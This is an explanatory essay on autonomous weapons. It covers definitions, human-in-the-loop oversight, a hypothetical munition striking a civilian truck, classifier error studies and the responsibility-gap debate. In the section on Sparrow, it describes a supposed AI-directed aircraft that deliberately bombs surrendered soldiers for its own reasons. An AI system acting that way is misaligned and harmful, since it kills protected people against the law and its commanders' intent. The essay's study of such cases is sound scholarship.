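# Autonomous weapons: why they blur moral responsibility and strain human oversight of lethal force

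## What autonomous weapons are, and what responsibility and oversight require

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some have existed for decades, such as the guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones include armed drones that search an area for something to destroy. Armed forces value these weapons because they react faster than people and can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to an operator. Opponents object, among other things, that such a weapon can kill someone whom no human chose to kill. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

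Investigators can ask a soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake what he saw and why he fired. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, the person who launched it may never have seen the victim, and the software contains sensor readings but no reasons for firing. How much this difference matters morally depends partly on which weapons count as autonomous, and governments have disagreed about that.

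### Defining the weapon by its function

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it. Many states and scholars use a similar definition. It depends only on whether the weapon can select and attack targets without a person's help after activation. It requires no minimum level of intelligence, so a purely mechanical device could qualify.

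The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the newer text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar definition in 2021, as Enemark notes in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a British parliamentary committee. The American wording may not last, because President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The update was due within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. That deadline passed in early September, and no new text seems to have become public since.

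Britain has used a much narrower definition. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence applied the word "autonomous" only to a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight.

Enemark's example of the Harpy shows that whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the definition used. The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. It searches a large area for enemy radar signals and crashes into the source, without needing a link to an operator. It is an autonomous weapon under the American and Red Cross definitions, since nobody selects the particular radar, but not under the 2017 British definition, because following a signal to its source doesn't require understanding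 anyone's intent. A state with many Harpies could therefore use the British definition to declare truthfully that it had no autonomous weapons.

The British ministry did give assurances that it neither had such weapons nor planned to develop them. Lundgren and Wood (2026) write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials seem to have written the strict definition with that political aim in mind. In 2022 Britain replaced the 2017 definition with a softer one, though it is still narrower than the American one.

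Broad definitions have drawbacks too. Lundgren and Wood build on the American wording, but they say it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, though the Pentagon's directive excludes mines in a separate clause. The wording could arguably also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and argues with them, if posting a message counts as engaging a target.

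Stricter definitions, however, can settle in advance whether autonomous weapons should be banned. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood reply that no state could lawfully field such a weapon, because nobody could establish beforehand how it would behave, so a ban would follow from the definition alone. They also report that government experts meeting in 2026 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that largely matches the American one. The functional definition is more useful for questions of responsibility because it identifies the point in an attack where human choice ends, whether the machine that takes over is simple or sophisticated.

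### A commander, a munition and a truck

In a simple hypothetical case, a commander launches a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles within a 10-by-10-kilometre area over two hours. The munition compares its sensor data with a target profile, the set of sensor features it treats as indicating a target. Nobody approves the individual attack, and within the two hours the munition hits a civilian truck.

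The American directive has a test for whether this counts as autonomous. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group. A particular model of tank is not, and "armoured vehicles" is a wider class still. So the commander has described a kind of thing and left the munition to find instances of it, which makes the attack autonomous. Had she spotted one column of tanks on a road and sent the same munition after that column alone, the attack would have been semi-autonomous, with the same airframe and the same warhead. (The munition itself, having both modes, would still fall under the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons.)

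Arguments about autonomous weapons often also involve decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to strike. If such a system had flagged the truck as an armoured vehicle and an officer had approved the strike, a person would have decided to attack it, perhaps on bad information and in a hurry. How much of a decision it was would depend on how closely the officer looked. Enemark warns that even a weapon that is not fully autonomous can leave people with less control than morality requires, because software has taken over enough of the steps.

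A remotely flown drone differs in another way, because its pilot sees the target on a screen and chooses to fire. The pilot may sit thousands of kilometres away, out of danger, but distance doesn't separate the pilot from that choice as autonomy would. Enemark sees no serious ethical concern in letting software handle such a drone's take-off, landing and navigation. A pilot who locks on to a tank and lets the software steer the last stretch has still chosen the target.

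### Where the supervisor stands

Military writers classify human supervision by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses the usual terms for each type.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must select or approve each target before the weapon attacks. Enemark describes one such arrangement as working on a "green-light" basis, with a built-in presumption against attacking whatever the software recommends. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can halt it. The presumption then favors attacking, because the attack proceeds if the supervisor does nothing. With a human *out of* the loop, no person takes part during the attack.

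Sources classify supervised weapons differently. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with autonomous weapons, while the directive it describes counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon. The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies them as "semi-autonomous". The directive's usage is the clearest, since a supervised weapon will still select and attack targets if nobody uses its veto switch.

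*Warfare* also gives a reason to doubt that the veto marks a sharp boundary. A commander who activates a sentry gun can usually turn it off again. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptors may likewise allow for human control, but no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. A veto that nobody has time to use differs little in practice from no veto. Moving from required human approval to a human veto is a larger change, because a strike then no longer needs a human act.

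The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a plan.

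Even when people are out of the loop, someone has decided to launch the weapon and has fixed the area, the duration and the kind of target. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon. It does not require manual control. On that reading, the commander in the truck case may have exercised all the required judgment before launch. The dispute over "meaningful human control", a standard for how much influence people must keep over an attack, is about whether that is enough.

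### Who answers for the truck

"Responsible" has several senses here, and arguments about autonomous weapons easily slide from one to another.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Everyone whose actions contributed to the strike has some of it, including the commander, the engineers who built the target profile and the driver who took that road. Causal responsibility alone doesn't make someone deserve blame, but moral responsibility does.

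Criminal responsibility requires an offence and, for serious crimes, a guilty mind, such as intent or recklessness. A machine has no mind in the legal sense. *Warfare* suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate for guilt than the weapon itself, but concedes that blaming that person may seem unfair when the weapon did something unpredictable.

Command responsibility covers only a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It does not apply when a commander launches an autonomous munition herself, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Any criminal liability she bears would be for her own act.

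Under state responsibility, a country answers to other states when its armed forces breach international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. It may owe reparation even if no individual soldier committed a crime. A commander can also deserve moral blame for carelessness that no court would punish.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual philosophical view that people can be responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions helped to cause it and they understood the situation well enough. The control condition requires that the person could have affected what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Because the knowledge condition covers what a person should have known, a commander who never asked whether civilians used the roads cannot plead ignorance.

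Before launch, our commander had control. She could have drawn a smaller area, set a shorter time or kept the munition on the ground. After launch, she may have had none. Her knowledge is harder to judge. She knew that the munition would attack something, and presumably that it sometimes makes mistakes, but she didn't know about this truck. Some philosophers think this general knowledge of risk isn't enough to blame her fairly. They call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that someone should answer for even though it would be unfair to blame any particular person.

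The word "fair" matters because an army can always name somebody to blame, fairly or not. Enemark uses the term predesignated scapegoat for a person who takes the blame for a function that he could neither understand nor interrupt.

### What effective oversight takes

Giving the munition a human supervisor does not by itself meet the control and knowledge conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk and derives four conditions that the supervisor would need to meet.

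1. Causal power. The supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace where everyone ignores the supervisor's interventions. For the truck, causal power means an abort command that reaches the munition in time.
2. Epistemic access. The supervisor knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The knowledge need not be perfect. An image sharp enough to tell a truck from an armoured carrier might do, along with some idea of how often the software confuses them.
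3. Self-control. The supervisor can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the condition fails.
4. Fitting intentions. The supervisor wants to prevent the harm. Someone who sees the truck, could abort and does not care meets the other conditions and still provides no oversight.

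Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. They therefore equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a design that leaves the supervisor without time or information deprives the army of a safeguard and also makes it wrong to blame the supervisor for the result.

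Effective oversight and moral responsibility probably do not require exactly the same things. A supervisor who is drunk during an attack lacks self-control when oversight is needed, but most people would still blame him because he had self-control when he started drinking. Similarly, a commander who knowingly launches a weapon she cannot recall can be blamed for that choice, even though she can no longer stop the attack. Sterz and colleagues wrote with the European Union's AI Act in mind, which exempts military systems, but none of the four conditions applies only to civilian work.

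### Three uncertainties

With autonomous weapons, ethical ambiguity means uncertainty about who decided, what those people knew or could control, and whether the harm was a wrong or an accident, all three of which arise in the truck example.

The commander decided that the munition should destroy armoured vehicles in the area, and the software classed this truck as one. Together these were enough to destroy the truck, but neither was a person's decision to attack it.

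The story leaves out facts that determine what people knew. Testers may have measured how often the munition mistakes trucks for armour, and the commander may or may not have received the figure. A supervisor may have had a video feed and a working abort command, or the feed may have frozen.

The strike on the truck may have been a wrong or an accident. The Department of Defense would class it as an "unintended engagement", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. But the department's directive tells designers to reduce the likelihood of such events to "acceptable levels", which it says does not mean the lowest possible risk. Officials may therefore have accepted in advance a rate of mistaken strikes that includes this one.

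The directive's list of causes of failure includes human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations, and each would point to different people. There may also have been no failure. If the truck's load happened to give it the outline and heat of an armoured carrier, the munition worked as designed, and any wrong lies with whoever judged that target profile good enough for roads that civilians use.

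## How the choice of target passes from a person to a machine

Armed forces normally select a target in stages. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's procedure for planned strikes. Staff start with a large pool of possible targets, collect intelligence on each one, check how reliable it is and assess whether an attack would be lawful. A commander then approves a shorter list. Just before the attack, someone confirms that the object in front of the weapon is the approved target.

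An autonomous weapon takes over the end of this process, choosing a specific vehicle on a specific road from a category such as "armoured vehicles". Sari expects its role to stay limited to this for the foreseeable future, because a munition carries far less computing power and data than a headquarters has.

### From authorisation to impact

Suppose the commander authorises the mission at noon, having fixed the kind of target, the 10-by-10-kilometre area and the two-hour limit. Engineers, probably years earlier, turned "armoured vehicle" into a target profile, such as a range of shapes and heat patterns. Someone also set a threshold for how closely an object must match the profile. Loosening the threshold helps the munition find tanks partly covered by mud or branches, which it would miss under a strict one, but also makes it attack more things that are not tanks.

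After launch, the munition works through the remaining steps without anyone's approval:

1. It flies over the area while its sensors pick out objects from the ground around them.
2. Its software compares each object with the profile and calculates how well they match.
3. If several objects pass the threshold, the software ranks them by rules that people wrote beforehand.
4. The munition tracks the top-ranked object, checks the match once more and dives.

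At 1.20 pm the munition dives on the truck. The commander had authorised an attack on something resembling an armoured vehicle, anywhere within an area of 100 square kilometres, before 2 pm. Which vehicle it attacked, and where and when, depended on its flight path and on who happened to be driving that afternoon. On a slightly different path, it might have come across a real troop carrier first.

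The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, but at noon there is no particular vehicle to check. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats the attack as beginning at activation, so the commander must judge at noon every strike the munition might make across the whole area and the full two hours. The ICRC accepts that this is workable only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. Sari argues instead that verification concerns a specific object, so the commander cannot complete it before the munition has found one. On this view, some of the checking passes to the machine, although the planners stay legally bound.

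### What can change in two hours

A reconnaissance flight in the morning may have shown empty roads. By one o'clock, families may be leaving a village along those roads, but the munition will still carry out an order based on what the flight showed.

Whether something is a lawful target can also change quickly. In an example from the ICRC, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. A tank's status is more stable because it is military by nature, but its crew may be trying to surrender.

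A strike can be unlawful even if the munition identifies its target correctly. A munition sent to find troop carriers may find one that has stopped beside a clinic, but the law still forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sari points out that nobody can weigh the two before knowing which vehicle the weapon will strike and what surrounds it.

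The commander's information gets more out of date with some weapons than with others. The Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, can search for about two and a half hours, whereas a missile fired at a known radar flies only briefly. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. But its radar sensor will not detect people standing next to the antenna.

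### The profile stands in for a lawful target

To be a lawful target, an object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances. No sensor measures either of those, so designers have to build the target profile from the heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals that sensors do measure.

*Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons, distinguishes a weapon's target profile from the set of things its user means to attack. An anti-vehicle mine might explode under any pressure above 150 kilograms, a profile that fits tanks but also tractors and buses. A weapon that homes in on engine heat has the same problem wherever civilian and military vehicles share a road. A commander who doesn't know that civilian engines fit the profile can't sensibly estimate the harm.

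Some target profiles match their intended targets much better than others. Sari notes that the Harpy identifies a hostile radar by its signal, which is the feature that defines the category. The ICRC, by contrast, imagines a weapon meant to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. A profile for armoured vehicles falls between these two. Most things with the outline of a troop carrier are troop carriers, but some armies build ambulances on the same hull, so a munition could destroy a legally protected ambulance without malfunctioning.

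### When nobody wrote the profile down

Engineers can state the mine's profile in one line. Many newer systems instead use a learned classifier, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled images. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and nobody specifies which features it should use. Rafael, the Israeli maker of the SPICE-250 guided bomb, says the weapon learns the characteristics of a target type this way before a strike. Sari reports that in standard use a pilot still assigns a particular target to each bomb.

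Moyes (2019) warned that when a weapon uses machine learning, commanders may not know which characteristics actually trigger an attack. The ICRC goes further and compares using a weapon to "blind firing" if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output.

However, a weapon can be predictable without being explainable. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, uses "predictability" to mean consistent behaviour across different conditions and "explainability" to mean reasoning that an operator can follow. A commander might reasonably accept a weapon that nobody could explain if thousands of trials, in conditions like those where she would use it, showed that it did not attack trucks.

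Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well vehicle recognition works when the location changes, using synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground day or night in any weather. On an older benchmark of ten military vehicles, a modern network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, which shows that much of the information distinguishing the vehicles was in the ground around them.

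On a newer benchmark of 40 civilian models, the network scored 96.8% on new images from the two kinds of terrain used in training. It scored 22.8% on three unfamiliar kinds, a drop that tests on the familiar terrain alone would have missed. Removing the background raised the lower score to just 30.8%, so misleading scenery explains only part of the drop.

Shaya also trained the network without images of ten models from the test's viewing angle, but included that angle for the other thirty. When the closest training images of the ten were 45 degrees from that angle, the network labeled 89.5% of the test images of those ten as one of the other thirty. The network had to choose one of the forty names, so a weapon that could decline to choose might do better. Shaya suggests passing such cases to a human analyst, which an autonomous munition on its way to a target cannot do.

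These results don't give an error rate for any weapon. Naming one of 40 models is harder than telling armour from trucks, and military developers have data that outsiders lack. But Shaya's network had stopped learning, and its accuracy still fell by three quarters when the terrain changed. This counts against GIGA's description of performance as constant in systems that stop learning before deployment, which it distinguishes from systems that keep learning during use. Systems that keep learning are even harder to vouch for, because their software changes after testing.

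### Camouflage, weather and decoys

An enemy will also try to make recognition fail. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on ordinary photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 for locating and naming vehicles without camouflage, but 56.8 for vehicles under foliage, nets or specialised covers. The researchers then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. This recovered a bit less than half of the loss, and the method requires developers to guess what camouflage the enemy will use.

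Most vehicles in those pictures were close up and easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. This is indirect evidence about the truck. Camouflage mostly helps real targets escape, which is primarily a military problem but may become a moral one if developers respond by loosening the threshold.

Patterns designed to mislead a detector can impair it more than nets do. In a test from *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), a detector scored 99.5% on plain vehicles and 38.2% on vehicles with camouflage that software had designed to defeat it. The scenes included rain, fog and different seasons, but the researchers changed only the background, so no fog came between the camera and the vehicle. The 99.5% score is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform in real bad weather. Bad weather affects radar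 much less, but radar has the weaknesses that Shaya found.

None of these experiments used decoys, which do the opposite by making a worthless object fit the target profile. The ICRC lists deception, false signals and hacking among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. If a munition hits an inflatable tank in an empty field, only the munition is wasted, but the enemy chooses where to put the decoy and could put it near civilians.

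Published scores can also leave out the distinction that matters most here, between civilian and military vehicles. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated software for military use but merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into one "vehicle" class. That was a sensible way to compare models trained on civilian pictures, but it meant a system could get a perfect score without distinguishing a bus from a tank.

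### Why a test score is not the risk of a mission

Even if a weapon is exactly as accurate in the field as it was in testing, the commander can't tell from its test score alone how likely she is to hit the wrong thing, because that also depends on how many of the objects in the area are targets. Suppose the sensors can pick out 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. The weapon detects 95% of targets and wrongly accepts 1% of everything else, and the army launches enough munitions to attack every object that the software accepts. The munitions will attack 19 of the 20 targets and about 10 of the other 980 objects, so about a third of the attacks will be on objects that aren't targets.

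If only 4 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the munitions will attack about 4 targets and still attack about 10 other things. About 72% of the attacks are then wrong, even though the weapon and its error rates have not changed.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong | Objects classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% | 97.0% |
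| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 72% | 99.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 99.0% |

The last column shows what people often mean by "accuracy", and it rises as a larger share of the attacks are wrong. The top row might describe a test range where half the objects are targets. A commander who read the results from that range would expect about one wrong attack in a hundred.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to systems that flag suspects in a population. If π is the share of objects that are targets, s the share of targets that the weapon accepts, and q the share of other objects that it wrongly accepts, then:

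P(target, given that the weapon accepted it) = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

The ratio s/q, here 95, measures how well the weapon separates targets from other things. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, shows that when 1% of cases are real, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. When only 4 objects in 1,000 are targets, it must be at least 249. The same bound applies to human judgment. A gunner with the same error rates, facing the same objects, would hit just as many trucks, so the calculation doesn't show that soldiers would do better.

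Our commander launches only one munition, which destroys itself in its first attack. If it comes across the objects in random order and attacks the first one it accepts as a target, the same percentages give the chance that it attacks the wrong object. These percentages depend on error rates that may not hold in the field. If unfamiliar terrain raised the false acceptance rate from 1% to 3%, the chance of a wrong attack with 20 targets present would rise from 34% to 61%. The 1% is also an average. The software might reject nearly every car but accept one common model of lorry half the time, in which case the risk would depend mostly on how many of those lorries are on the road.

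Testers can give the commander estimates of s and q, but not of π, which depends on where the enemy and the civilians are that afternoon. If the enemy's vehicles leave the area after launch, any attack the munition then makes will be on the wrong target. She can make a rough estimate of π from intelligence about traffic and enemy positions, but it is disputed whether knowing the risk roughly is enough to make it fair to blame her.

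The arithmetic also helps explain why some older autonomous weapons have caused less concern. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and under human supervision. A ship's gun that targets incoming missiles encounters few other objects that move like one. A munition over farmland with roads and villages is much more likely to mistake something else for a target. The ICRC also reports growing military interest in using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

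### Mines, missiles and artillery

A fair objection is that commanders have never known exactly whom their weapons would kill. An artillery crew shelling a crossroads can't be sure who will be there when the shells land. A mine can kill someone years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. *Warfare* treats today's autonomous weapons as tools that operators wield, even if operators now switch on a device instead of making a physical gesture.

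Artillery is the weakest of these comparisons because the crew makes a different kind of choice from our commander's. Article 36 distinguishes applying force to a "where and when" from applying it to a "what". The artillery crew fixes a place and a time but not who will be there, while our commander fixed a kind of object and left the place and time open. Someone can therefore look at the crossroads just before the crew fires, but doing the same for the munition would mean watching 100 square kilometres for two hours.

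When a crew finds a radar and fires a homing missile at it, the missile only refines its aim. But Sari notes that if the crew widens the settings so that the missile can lock on to any target of a given class within a search area, the missile starts to do what the Harpy does. This suggests that the difference between homing missiles and the Harpy is one of degree.

Mines are the closest precedent. The ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Sari rejects the comparison because a mine only reacts to whatever touches it, while the Harpy searches for candidates and compares them with a library. But the resemblance seems more important to the question of who chose the victim, because in both cases someone activates a device that then attacks whatever fits its profile. Handing the final choice to a machine is therefore not new. The precedent is not reassuring, though, since the harm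 mines did to civilians led many states to ban the anti-personnel kind.

An autonomous munition threatens a whole district, while a mine threatens only the spot where it lies. But a mine explodes under a bus as readily as under a tank, and a munition that rejects 99% of non-targets spares most of what a minefield or a barrage would destroy.

If autonomous weapons differ fundamentally from earlier weapons, the most likely reason is opacity. Nobody can fully specify what sets off a learned classifier, as anyone can for an anti-vehicle mine. But that opacity comes from machine learning, not from autonomy itself. The Harpy, for example, chooses among radars without human help by comparing their signals with a stored list that its makers compiled in advance.

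## The argument that no one can fairly be blamed

If nobody chose the truck as a target, and the commander had only a rough idea of the risk, perhaps no one deserves blame for destroying it. Two philosophers developed the standard versions of this argument. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied it to machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used it to argue that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, call Sparrow's argument the most important one against such weapons, but they reject it.

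### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers specify how they will behave. Someone who uses such a machine as specified takes on responsibility for the results. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases whoever had control is responsible, and for Matthias control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.

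Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a rover across Mars in a sandstorm. Each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody had control, so nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a rover that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to find its own way. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that led there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars.

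Errors by a machine that learns by trial and error need not be defects, because it has to make some mistakes to improve. The maker of a learning lift may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the shortest possible, but cannot predict that the lift will strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

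The munition that hit the truck fits this account only partly. If its software stopped learning before launch, the army could test the same version it later used, which the lift's maker cannot do. But Matthias thinks programmers lose some control with any neural network, because they can check it only by running test cases. He also lists missile targeting among the systems that operate where their makers can't observe them.

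He would probably not accept the munition's measured error rate as grounds for blaming the commander. In a footnote he considers a statistic such as "97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance" and dismisses it because it doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. Much of the later disagreement is about whether he was right to dismiss it.

### Sparrow's case for a ban

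Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers knowing they have laid down their weapons and surrendered. It does so for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or because it wants revenge for destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial for the aircraft's attack.

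His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A means of fighting is just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for its choices.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible for them either.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to use the weapon.

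Sparrow does not state the fifth step, but he needs it, because he argues by elimination.

Sparrow defends the opening requirement mainly as a matter of respect. Killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted. The requirement also has a practical purpose, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. A weapon fails his test only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, so the single case of the truck proves little. He suggests that anti-personnel mines fail because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill, which would mean that even a weapon with no intelligence can fail the test.

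Programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if the engineers warned the army that the munition confuses some lorries with troop carriers, Sparrow would hold responsible whoever used it despite the warning. His deeper reason for excusing programmers is that a machine able to learn from experience may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. In the lorry case the warning matters more, and engineers who never measured the confusion, or who hid it, have no excuse.

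The commander is the hardest person to excuse from blame. Sparrow concedes that if autonomy only makes a weapon somewhat unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who accepts the risk of stray shells is responsible for where they land. He thinks the commander can no longer fairly be blamed when machines "are really choosing their own targets", because the commander doesn't control the choice.

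It is unclear whether our munition really chooses its target. It selects one in the Pentagon's sense, since no person picks the truck. Sparrow has in mind a more sophisticated machine that acts on its own beliefs and values and can revise them. He writes that existing autonomous weapons remain comparable to other long-range weapons, which would leave our commander responsible. But he also says that autonomous weapons differ from others in their capacity to choose their own targets, and his examples include LOCAAS, an American munition then in development that would search 33 square miles for armoured vehicles and other targets. The argument looks stronger than it is if readers confuse the Pentagon's sense of selecting with Sparrow's sense of choosing.

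Few people dispute that the machine itself cannot be blamed. Sparrow argues that guilt implies punishment would be appropriate, and that punishment requires someone whose suffering can move us. An army could destroy a munition as a penalty, but nobody would feel remorse on learning that it had destroyed the wrong one. A machine whose suffering could move us would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a moral person at risk.

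An army could decree that the commander takes the blame. Sparrow thinks this only moves the injustice from the dead to the officer, who would face punishment for something she could not control.

### Agent or tool

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, replies that a weapon either is a moral agent or is not. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may then also have rights, and switching it off could be a serious wrong.

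Robillard believes such weapons are not agents. He sees the software as a set of human decision procedures, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers carries them out. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made. This description fits the truck case well if engineers wrote the target profile by hand. They decided that a certain outline and heat pattern would count as armour, and the munition applied their decision. With a learned classifier, nobody decided which features would count, but people did decide to rely on the training and to field the result.

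Sparrow had anticipated the claim that there is nothing between a tool and a responsible agent, and he offered child soldiers as a counterexample. They make real choices, which commanders do not fully control, but are too young to bear full responsibility for killing. He expects autonomous weapons to enter the same middle ground and stay there for the foreseeable future.

Simpson and Müller agree that the middle ground exists. In 1993 two ten-year-olds in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller hold that no one was fully responsible for his death, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they deny that the same is true of killings by child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it is negligent,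 and is therefore responsible for the outcome.

A defender of Sparrow could say that Kony wanted atrocities, whereas a commander who uses a well-tested machine for a lawful attack is not negligent at all. That seems right. But the better the machine is, the more its remaining errors resemble ordinary accidents, and Sparrow doesn't think anyone has to be to blame for those.

### What the commander controls

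Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and asks what exactly the commander controls. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

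She controlled whether there was a munition in the air that might strike something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and argues that control over it is enough to meet the control condition, even though she did not control the destruction of this particular truck. If she had launched the munition in almost the same conditions, it might have hit another vehicle or nothing.

To make this plausible, he describes a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer is obviously responsible, although he does not control which victim dies. Because the killer has murderous intentions and the commander does not, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which a mountain rescue leader orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader may not deserve any blame, but has to explain the decision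 and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable. The leader would also be blameworthy only if the decision was reckless or negligent, given the evidence at the time.

Our commander is answerable in the same way, but whether she is also to blame depends on what she knew. At the illustrative error rates used earlier, the munition had at least a one-in-three chance of attacking the wrong object when targets were scarce. If she knew of odds like these and launched near villages anyway, she was reckless. But if testers had given her good reason to expect one wrong attack in a hundred, she may have a fair excuse.

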